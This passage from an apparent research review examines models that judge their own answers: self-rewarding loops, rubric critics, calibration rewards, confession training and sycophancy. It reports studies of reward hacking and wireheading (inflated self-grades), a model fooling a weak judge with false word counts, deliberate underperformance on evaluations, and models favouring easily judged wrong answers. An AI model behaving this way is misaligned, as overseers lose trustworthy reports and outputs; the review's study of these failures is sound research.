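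Freezing the judge also can't fix every fault. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents that had to follow rules while carrying out tasks, with the same model as policy and critic. In one setting, every attempt at the task failed, so the model could not learn from the outcomes which attempts were better. The critic caught every broken rule, yet training on its verdicts had no effect. Training with a frozen copy of the critic failed in the same way, whereas a rule written in code worked in every run. *RLVP* attributes the failure to the critic's false alarm rate of about 6% rather than to its changing standards.

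Meta-Rewarding offers better evidence that a judge can go wrong as it changes during training, since its judge came to give higher scores to the same answers. But that model was trained directly on its own judgments. Yuan and colleagues' judge changed only because training on answers updated the weights it shared with the model writing them, and its agreement with people rose slightly. The way a judge changes may therefore matter more than whether it changes at all.

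### Self-reward in production models

Developers of large models have adopted self-reward for requests that are hard to check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of how well models judge responses, taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%. Voting reduces random errors but does not correct a preference that most of the votes share.

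The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a fuller account of how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with over a trillion parameters, to judge its own responses. Moonshot first taught K2 to judge through supervised fine-tuning on preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a general request, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against written criteria, or *rubrics*. Some rubrics apply to every response and cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Others forbid particular tricks, such as opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why the response is good. Human annotators add more rubrics for particular kinds of request.

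Moonshot tries to stop the critic from drifting by tying it to tasks with known answers. While K2 trains on mathematics, programming and other checkable tasks, Moonshot also uses its attempts and their results to update the critic. The idea is that a critic that keeps learning to recognise correct solutions will also judge essays and advice better. Moonshot reports that the method brought broad improvements, including in creative writing, but gives no figures. The report describes the model judging its own outputs but also mentions refining a "critic model", so K2 and the critic may not share weights throughout.

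Checkable tasks can correct only some of the critic's mistakes. An answer key will reveal that the critic approved a wrong proof, but not that it prefers an overconfident tone in a reply about a career change. Updates from checkable tasks could even encourage that preference if correct solutions to mathematics problems tend to sound more certain than wrong ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

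Moonshot warns that the rubrics may favour confident, assertive responses even where a question is ambiguous, because the rules penalize disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" and the rubrics reward a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. This is a prediction from the wording of the rubrics, not a measurement of K2's answers, but the same mechanism lengthened answers in the earlier loops.

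DeepSeek's V4 also serves as its own reward model. DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, and the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters (DeepSeek, 2026). To measure how self-reward affected V4's answers, DeepSeek would need to train a second copy with a separate judge that has similar preferences, which would be very expensive at that size.

### Effects that a separate judge would also have

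A separate judge with the same preferences should lengthen answers just as much as self-judging does, and Zhou and colleagues' results support this. Mistral-7B's answers grew by 37% over three rounds when a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward, chose the pairs, compared with 24% when the model judged itself. Skywork-Reward also raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.2% to 15.9%, while self-judging left it about level, so the separate judge was rewarding more than length. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, replacing the model's own verdicts with those of a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model made the first round's results worse, and the researchers suspect that a preference for length was the cause.

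Training with a separate judge can also lower accuracy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and scientific questions, with separate verifiers checking each answer against a list of criteria. The answers became more complete, because the criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included. They also became less correct, less concise and less relevant, even with the stronger verifiers. Similarly, any judge that applied Kimi K2's rubrics faithfully would push the answers towards confidence, whether or not it shared K2's weights.

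In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the same model writes and judges the answers. Sharing weights in this way could affect the results only from the second round, after training on answers had changed the judge. That training raised the judge's agreement with people from 78.7% to 80.4%, a gain too small to explain much of the change in the answers.

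## How separate the two roles are inside one model

In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the model's answers changed a great deal while its judgments hardly changed, although both came from the same weights. This is possible because a model's output depends on its prompt as well as its weights. Training can therefore change how a model answers questions with little effect on how it judges answers, or the reverse.

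### Solving a problem and judging a solution

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared how training their models to solve problems and training them to judge solutions affected their judging. The table gives the models' accuracy, in percent, at judging another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
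| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems does not make a model better at judging answers. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but at seven billion parameters, practice at solving improved judging almost as much as practice at judging did. Three models are too few to tell whether size explains the difference.

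The smallest model also judged its own solutions poorly after practice at solving problems. A plain majority vote among 32 attempts at each problem scored 54.2% on MATH500 and 15.8% on Minerva. When the model's verdicts helped to choose among the attempts, the scores fell to 53.0% and 13.6%. On two other tests the verdicts made almost no difference.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a much larger model from the Chinese company Meituan, also states that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to assess their own work. This support is not fully independent, because several of Chen's co-authors work at Meituan.

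A model can misjudge responses to a problem that it can solve. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models to solve problems and, separately, to choose the better of two responses to each one. The models chose the worse response on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this problem correctly, but as a judge it preferred a response that answered 4 and criticised the one that answered 10.

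When the prompt included the correct answer, all the models judged with about 95% accuracy. They could compare a response with a known answer, but often failed to work out the correct answer while judging.

Across different models, stronger solvers tend to be better judges. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) points out that this is a fact about rankings, and can hold even if no single model is consistent between its two roles. A large, well-trained model may be good at both tasks without either skill improving the other, so a developer can't use the ranking to predict what training on one task will do to the other.

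Sun and colleagues tested that more directly. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve each problem and then give its verdict in the same output, and they varied which part they rewarded.

| Reward for | Judging accuracy (%) | Wrong verdicts on solvable problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 56.7 | 37.3 |
| Solution only | 53.4 | 44.5 |
| Verdict only | 62.5 | 30.4 |
| Both | 65.5 | 21.1 |

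Rewarding only the solution made the verdicts worse, even though the model wrote its solutions inside the judging prompt during training. The model seems to have needed an incentive to use its solution when judging, which the combined reward provided.

### Separate machinery for computing and checking

A model may also use different parts of its network to compute an answer and to check one. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read short worked solutions, some with an error such as 5 + 8 = 16, and had to label each one valid or invalid without writing out any reasoning. To find the components responsible, the researchers estimated how the verdict would change if internal activity from a prompt with an error replaced the activity from a matching prompt without one.

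The verdicts relied heavily on attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text. The relevant heads were in the lower and middle layers and checked whether the numbers in the solution matched each other. The models computed the sum itself mainly in higher layers, too late for those heads to use it. When the researchers added activity from the higher layers to the lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

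Small models do not necessarily have this gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly judged both solutions in a pair, one with an error and one without, about 60% of the time. A version of the same size with extensive mathematical training did so about 99% of the time.

Producing harmful text is similarly separate from understanding it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a tiny fraction of a model's weights sharply reduced its harmful responses but left it largely able to recognise and explain harm.

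### Taste in writing

We might expect taste to be harder to separate between the two roles, because a model that learns to write in a familiar style could come to prefer that style as a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) tested this on two families of open seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The developers of both families had released the base model and a copy after each later stage of training: SFT, DPO and, for OLMo-2, a final stage of reinforcement learning.

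Every copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable a story was by its *surprise score*, the logarithm of its perplexity, which is lower for more predictable stories. They computed it with the other family's base model, which was not used in the writer's training.

Every copy also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Because base models can't reliably follow instructions, the researchers did not ask for a written verdict. They read off the probability that the next token would be "A" or "B", averaged it over both display orders, and fitted

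p_x = a + b(s_x − s_y) + c(log ℓ_x − log ℓ_y),

where p_x is the probability of choosing story x over story y, s is a story's surprise score and ℓ is its length. For this fit, the scores came from the base model of the family that wrote the stories. A negative b means that the judge prefers predictable stories. If judges acquired the writers' taste, b would become more negative at each stage.

| Stage | OLMo-2 surprise score | OLMo-2 judge's b | Zephyr surprise score | Zephyr judge's b |
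|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 | −0.057 | 2.105 | +0.024 |
| SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.048 | 24.9% lower | +0.023 |
| DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 | 24.0% lower | +0.076 |
| Final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 | – | – |

The writing became clearly more predictable, but the judges' preferences hardly changed. After SFT, the typical probability of each token in Zephyr's writing rose from about 12% to 21%. For OLMo-2, the change in b from the base model to the final one raised the chance of picking the more predictable story in an average pair by only about half a percentage point. Zephyr's b moved in the opposite direction.

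Ten prompts are too few to rule out a larger shift. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimate a one-sided 95% upper limit of 2.7 points on the shift for an average pair, and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model favoured predictable stories by only about 2.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a doubling of that preference. The true limit may be higher, because their statistical method can understate uncertainty with so few prompts.

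Another weakness of the pairs is that each compared stories from two training stages, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to distinguish from a preference for stories from later stages. The two researchers tried to build pairs from a single writer instead, but too many of the less predictable stories didn't make sense. In eight sample pairs, they preferred the more predictable story six times, so a judge with the same preference might be correctly choosing the better story.

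The judges did change in other ways. When asked which story was "more creative", both base models usually preferred a real story to the same words in random order, but every trained judge did so less than half the time. Zephyr's SFT copy chose the scrambled words in 87% of pairs. All the judges passed this check when asked which story was "better", so the table uses that wording.

Length and position also came to affect the models' judgments more. Under the "creative" question, the length coefficient c rose from 0.005 to 0.108 for OLMo-2 and from 0.121 to 0.202 for Zephyr. Swapping the display order initially changed each model's probabilities by 0.15 on average. By the end of training, it changed OLMo-2's by 0.37 and Zephyr's by 0.21. Under the "better" question, Zephyr's preference for long stories also grew, but OLMo-2 increasingly favoured short ones.

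These results concern how ordinary training affects judging. Nobody trained these models to evaluate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge that learned to prefer unusual prose would start writing it.

### Harmful preferences

Values can spread widely within one role, as in *emergent misalignment*, where a model trained on bad answers in one field starts to give harmful answers in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced this in OpenAI models by SFT on incorrect advice and by reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. They traced much of it to an internal feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening that feature made an ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. If training a model to give harmful verdicts strengthened the same feature, its own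 answers could get worse too.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash found a similar spread in judges. They trained two reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with labels that marked the harmful response as the better one, and then tested them on 799 pairs from eight fields, including careers, law and home safety. Before this training, the models had almost always scored the sound response higher.

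For comparison, Puri and Prakash trained the corresponding language models on the same data, using SFT on the harmful responses or DPO on the pairs. They counted a language model as favouring the harmful response if it gave that response a higher average log-probability per token. All figures are percentages of test pairs in which the model favoured the harmful response.

| Model tested | Llama-3.1-8B, financial data | Llama-3.1-8B, medical data | Qwen3-8B, financial data | Qwen3-8B, medical data |
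|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Language model after SFT | 56.1 | 54.2 | 47.4 | 46.3 |
| Language model after DPO | 71.2 | 66.8 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Reward model after training | 95.5 | 87.6 | 95.7 | 91.5 |

The reward models' preferences reversed almost completely, including in fields absent from the training data. A control model trained to prefer the politer of two sound responses favoured harmful advice in only 9.5% of pairs, so the harmful labels caused most of the change. Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The gap is large, but the two measures are not equivalent, because the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as its advice.

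These results do not show that a shared model would give harmful answers after learning harmful verdicts. A reward model has no way to write an answer, because a single numerical output replaces the layer that chooses words. Its score is

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y),

where h is the network's internal state at the last token and w is a list of weights, the *scalar head*. Puri and Prakash tested these models only as scorers. They did not use the scores to train another model either, so harm through the reward route also remains untested in their work.

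In a shared model, the verdict comes from the ordinary output layer. If the model chooses between "A" and "B", then

log [p(A) / p(B)] = (u_A − u_B) · h,

where u_A and u_B are that layer's weights for the two letters. The verdict depends on one direction in the internal state at one position, whereas an answer depends on many directions at every position in the text. Training could therefore reverse the verdict and leave the answers largely alone. But there is also a reason for concern. The scalar head barely moved during Puri and Prakash's training, so nearly all of the change happened in the layers below it. In a shared model, those layers would also produce the answers.

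Their language models provide weak evidence that a model can prefer harmful responses without writing them. After DPO, Llama gave the harmful response the higher probability in about 70% of pairs, yet the researchers found no misaligned responses among 800 answers that DPO-trained models gave to open-ended questions. After SFT, 1.2% to 8% of answers were misaligned. However, these questions were far from the training topics, and even the Llama reward models scored the harmful response higher in only 17% and 37% of pairs built around them. Questions about medicine or money might have produced a different result.

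No published study appears to have trained a model on harmful or biased verdicts and then tested the answers that the same model writes. Puri and Prakash's data would suit such a test. One copy of a language model could learn to pick the harmful response as the better one, while a second copy learned from the correct labels. Both copies would then write their own advice, in the field they were trained on and in others.

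Experiments in the opposite direction give mixed results. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that when harmful training changed how GPT-4.1 models behaved, their descriptions of themselves changed too. This suggests some link between the two roles, although describing its own character is a different task for a model from evaluating a response.

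*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found a clearer split. Models trained on false answers stated the falsehoods, but still gave true answers more probability on multiple-choice questions. The more strongly a model disbelieved its training answers, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. Training a judge to approve solutions it can recognise as wrong might create a similar conflict. Chen, Ma and colleagues did something close to this when they swapped VeriThinker's two sentences, but they were studying the length of its solutions rather than its values.

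### When a change is likely to carry over

Written reasoning is one way to connect the two roles. A judge that writes out its own answer before giving a verdict can refer to that answer when it checks the response. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found only a weak correlation between answering and judging ability under standard prompts. Letting each judge refer to its own answer raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. Reinforcement learning on judgments that include the judge's own answer may therefore also train the model to answer.

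Similarity between prompts probably matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful answers and tested them on 822 varied prompts. They used the original models' internal activity to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. Responses tended to be less harmful the farther away the prompt was, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before the harmful training, the correlation was close to zero.

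The format of the training examples also had a large effect. When Li, Dai and colleagues changed the format but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into short pieces of code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. By analogy, training with a judging prompt phrased as ordinary conversation ("Is this good advice?") should affect answers more than training with a rigid template that asks for a list of scores. This is a guess, because these experiments trained models to answer, not to judge.

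A distinctive format does not guarantee that the two roles stay separate. VeriThinker's two stock sentences are very different from a solution, yet learning to use them shortened the models' solutions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows that even good behaviour can carry over to the wrong setting. The training examples in its gender-equality experiment were all appropriate in their own context, but the rate of misaligned responses in a different context rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

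Judging teaches habits that could harm the model's own answers. A judge that compares pairs must often choose the better of two poor responses. If the model carries that habit into its own answers, it may commit to one option when it should say that neither is right.

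## Honesty and confidence

A model's honesty depends on more than whether its answers are true. Suppose a model falsely tells a shopper that a twice-discounted coat costs £35, when it costs £36. If the model adds that it is 95% sure, but only 60% of the answers it gives with that much confidence are right, it is also poorly *calibrated*, because its stated confidence does not match its accuracy. If it noticed a mistake in its working but presented the answer as sound, it also failed to report its own fault. Accuracy, calibration and the reporting of faults can change separately. For example, a model might learn to solve more problems but still claim success when it fails.

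In experiments on confidence and self-report, a model usually evaluates an answer it has just written. What the model learns depends on how the developer rewards the evaluation.

### How the reward shapes a self-grade

Suppose a model gives an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, then grades it with a number g between 0 and 1. If the reward is the grade itself, the best grade is always 1. Now suppose the reward is 1 − (g − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

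1 − p(1 − g)² − (1 − p)g² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (g − p)².

Only the last term depends on the grade, and it is zero when g equals p. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.6, a grade of 0.6 scores 0.76 on average, while a grade of 1 scores 0.60. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*, and the squared error (g − c)² is the Brier score.

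Similar-looking rewards can lack this property. The table shows the expected reward for the same answer under four rules. The last rule, from *V1*, gives no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the correct value.

| Reward | Grade of 0.6 | Grade of 1 | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grade itself | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 minus the squared error | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 1 minus the absolute error | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1 |
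| 1 minus the absolute error, if the error is at most 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

*V1* adds the threshold to stop the model from giving every program a safe, middling score. The threshold makes sense for a judge that has to pick a winner, but it also teaches the model to sound sure when it is not.

### A model that sets its own reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested the first rule in the table. *Wireheading* means gaining reward by controlling how it is measured instead of doing the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

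In the coupled condition, the model answered, graded its answer and received the grade as its reward. In the decoupled condition, it still graded its answer, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. A control received the same outside reward but did not grade its answers.

With coupled grades, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while their measured quality was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the sums right. Decoupling reduced inflation to about 0.55 on summaries and to near zero or below on the other two tasks.

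Some of the remaining 0.55 may reflect a difference in scale. Africa and Ting measured summaries by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases they share with a reference summary. A decent summary can score 0.2, so a model that grades it 0.75 is not necessarily overconfident. The gap in quality between the coupled model and the control is more convincing, because both figures use the same scale.

The reward in the decoupled condition did not depend on the grade, so the model also had no incentive to grade accurately. The result shows that removing the incentive to inflate grades helps, but not how well a model can learn to grade itself. The experiment covers only two small models and three simple tasks.

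Few developers would use a model's grade of its own response as the whole reward, but when one model both writes and judges responses, training can drift in the same direction. Dash and colleagues saw this in a self-rewarding run that collapsed. They add that a model may most overrate the responses it writes most easily, because its writing and judging start with the same biases.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

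In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) combined a reward for correct answers with the squared-error rule. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence g. Its reward is c − (g − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the model honestly reports p, its probability of being right, its expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

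They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to make the answers to certain questions uncertain. The table also gives averages on six other tests. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by stated confidence. The models in the bottom two rows were trained first on correctness, then on the squared-error reward alone, and differ in which parts of the output received credit for that reward.

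| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy (%) | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Calibration, credited to analysis and grade | 62.0 | 0.08 | 52.8 | 0.25 |
| Calibration, credited to whole output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

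The model trained only on correctness serves as a control because it was trained to generate answers but not to evaluate them. The model trained on both rewards was far better calibrated than this control and lost less than a point of accuracy on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues found much the same when they trained on mathematics, where accuracy was 72.7% with the calibration reward and 72.9% without it. Calibration also improved in OLMo-2 and Qwen3 models, though by less in Qwen3.

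Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. In their results, calibration error fell on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose towards the model's very high confidence, but grew from 0.40 to 0.46 on the other tests. The model trained for correctness gave confidence levels of 85% to 100% almost everywhere, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it happened to get about 90% of the questions right.

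The better-calibrated model wrote more, averaging 249 tokens per response on HotpotQA against 92 for the control. Most of the extra length was the analysis of uncertainty. When told to skip that analysis, the model averaged 113 tokens and its calibration error rose to 0.09, still much lower than the control's.

Good calibration did not require shared weights. A separate model of the same size, trained to predict whether the control's answers were right, had errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. These tests also did not examine how the answers were worded. A model could report 60% confidence in a separate field and still write as assertively as Kimi K2's rubrics encourage.

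One version of the training made the model's answers less accurate. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, Damani and colleagues used SFT to teach a model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's analyses of uncertainty. This improved calibration further, but accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the SFT stage. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from this formatting error.

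Critiques can also teach calibration, though the evidence is weaker. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked a model 2,000 questions and had GPT-4o critique its stated confidence in each answer, using a reference solution. The model was then trained by SFT to reproduce the critiques. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 65.1% to 69.0% and its calibration error fell from 0.226 to 0.179. On altered mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, but calibration error fell only slightly, from 0.609 to 0.588. Results on simple factual questions hardly changed.

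Judging from the percentages, each of the first two tests had about 230 questions, so the accuracy gains amount to roughly nine more correct answers on the first and five more on the second. Copies trained on the model's own answers with adjusted confidence scores achieved some of the same gains, and one did slightly better in mathematics. The critiques could also have taught the model how to solve the problems. Prompting models to critique their own confidence, without training them, made their calibration worse on factual questions.

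### Admitting failure

After ordinary training on answers, how often a model admits failure can depend largely on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to admit failed attempts at a puzzle in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target. They then trained it with rewards only for solving the puzzle. Across 20 runs of the same training, the resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of their failures.

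Even rounding errors could make this much difference. Feng and colleagues kept the random seed fixed and changed only how the computer split up each batch of examples, which affects rounding but not the underlying mathematics. Admissions ranged from 19% to 85%. They did not train these models as judges, but their result suggests that a comparison between one judge-trained model and one control could show a large difference in candour that the judge training did not cause.

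GRPO can also accidentally discourage admissions, because it penalizes the sentence that admits a failure along with the rest of the failed response. In a small pilot, exempting that sentence from the penalty raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average, but larger follow-ups did not show that it made the runs more consistent. Penalizing drift from the starting model on failed attempts worked better, roughly halving the variation between runs, though it made the small model somewhat less accurate. A seven-billion-parameter model solved slightly more puzzles with the drift penalty, and its false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures.

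DeepSeek rewarded accurate self-reports directly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a dedicated verifier easily found flaws. They trained the model to follow each proof with an analysis of its faults and a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier gave the proof its own score s, and a correctly formatted output earned

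0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where m measures whether the faults in the analysis are real and justify the score. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model reports its faults accurately and nothing if the model calls it perfect. A perfect proof that the model recognizes as perfect earns 1. Because the formula uses absolute error, it teaches the model to give its best guess at the grade, not a calibrated probability.

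The factor m guards against a problem with any reward based only on verdicts. Shao and colleagues point out that a verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score, even if it described faults that did not exist. When they also rewarded the verifier for sound analysis, the average quality of its analyses, as rated by another model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. A model can therefore learn to give correct verdicts without learning to give honest reasons for them.

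After an extensive search over many attempts, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 for its proofs on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. Its scores for its own proofs were useful too, since the proofs it rated best out of 32 were much better than average. But Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a copy trained without the self-assessment reward, so the reward's effect on the proofs is unknown.

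### Training models to confess

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

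In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations it did not confess would be higher. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confess to genuine confusion.

OpenAI also tested using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to label its sentences with false word counts, which fooled the judge while the true accuracy of its answers fell. Its confessions still improved, until it admitted nearly every failure.

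*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that confessing is easier than keeping up a lie. For example, an honest attempt at a programming task might have a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, so the trick earns more reward for the answer. But the model can then easily show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that confession more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than trying to fool the judge as well. The argument is weaker when the model doesn't know that it made a mistake, which fits the pattern of misses.

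In the before-and-after comparison, training mainly changed the confessions that followed bad behaviour. The model became much more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective. It seemed to get worse at confessing on one test, where models deliberately underperform to avoid a rule against deploying highly capable models. In most of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain why.

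There is less evidence about the answers themselves. The decline in the word-count experiment came from using a weak judge to reward answers, so it doesn't show that confession training did harm. OpenAI trained a control without confessions, but neither account gives figures comparing the quality of the two models' answers.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) measured side effects in *Spilling the Beans*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. The trained model became far more willing to admit to hidden goals that its instructions had told it to conceal. It also tended to give short answers without reasoning, which hurt its performance on difficult tests until the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

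As another side effect, the model followed its system instructions less often when they conflicted with a user's request, 61% of the time instead of 72%. Li and colleagues traced this to the false answers in the training data, not the admissions. Training on the first half of each exchange, without the admissions, also made the model worse at recognizing its own errors. When asked whether its answer was true, it was right 72% of the time, down from 99%, where guessing would give 50%.

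### Answers that are easy to judge

A model rewarded for judging its own answers well could learn to write answers that are easy to judge, and the easiest are often obviously wrong. If the reward depends only on squared error, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets at most 0.76 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer that the model grades 0 gets 1.

Training pushes the model this way only if the answer receives credit for the verdict. When a model writes an answer y and then a verdict v in a single output, a basic reinforcement learning update moves the weights in the direction

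A [∇ log π(y | x) + ∇ log π(v | x, y)],

where A is the advantage. If A includes the reward for the verdict, the first term makes answers that were easy to judge more likely. A developer can avoid this by applying that reward only to the verdict's tokens. Putting a finished answer in the prompt of a separate judging example also works, and Chen, Wang and colleagues and Duo and colleagues both did this. The answers can still change through the shared weights, but the update no longer favours them for being easy to judge.

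Damani and colleagues observed the extreme form of this failure. When they applied the calibration reward to the whole output, accuracy fell from 63.0% to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence in them. When they applied it only to the analysis and the grade, accuracy was 62.0%, which suggests that learning to state confidence had only a small direct effect on accuracy, about one point.

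A strong enough reward for correctness can also prevent the collapse. The combined reward of Damani and colleagues does this because its average value, p², rises with p, the chance that the answer is right. If a logarithmic score replaces the squared error, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns zero. In a simple guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time and scored zero, while one trained with squared error scored 34.4%. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score still reached 59.5%, so a bad incentive doesn't always lead to collapse.

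In DeepSeekMath-V2, the reward for a proof depends partly on the model's self-report, but the proof's own score carries about three times the weight. Suppose every proof is either perfect or worthless, and a given proof has a chance p below one half of being perfect. If the model reports that proof as worthless and justifies the score, its average reward is 0.24 + 0.52p. Improving the proof always raises the average reward, so the model has no reason to write a bad one on purpose.

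*V1* warns of a possible related problem, the "Empty Solution Loop", in which a model writes trivially wrong programs because it can easily reject them as a judge. To prevent this, the researchers have the model practice judging a pair of programs only if at least one is correct. Their own training seems unlikely to cause the loop, because it rewards programs for passing tests and applies the judging reward to separate outputs.

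In a milder version that would be harder to notice, a model might keep its answers correct but make them vaguer or less ambitious so that it could assess them more reliably. Damani and colleagues' tests would miss this because they have short, definite answers. Researchers could find out whether it happens by repeating the comparison on open-ended questions with two copies of the model, letting the verdict's reward train the answer in only one of them.

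## Sycophancy toward users and graders

Training a model to judge responses might make it less sycophantic. Suppose a model correctly answers that a coat discounted twice costs £36, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Isn't it £35?" A model that has practised finding errors might notice that the user added the two discounts together, and keep its answer.

Practice at judging responses could also make the model give in more easily when users object. A judge learns to look for faults, and some developers balance its training data so that half the solutions are wrong. On easy questions, the model's own answers may be right nine times out of ten. If it re-examines them as though half were wrong, it will abandon too many correct answers.

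A model that learns to judge responses from human preferences, rather than from an answer key, might learn that people prefer agreement, and then agree more in its own answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic preference dataset, using 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although people also favoured truthful responses.

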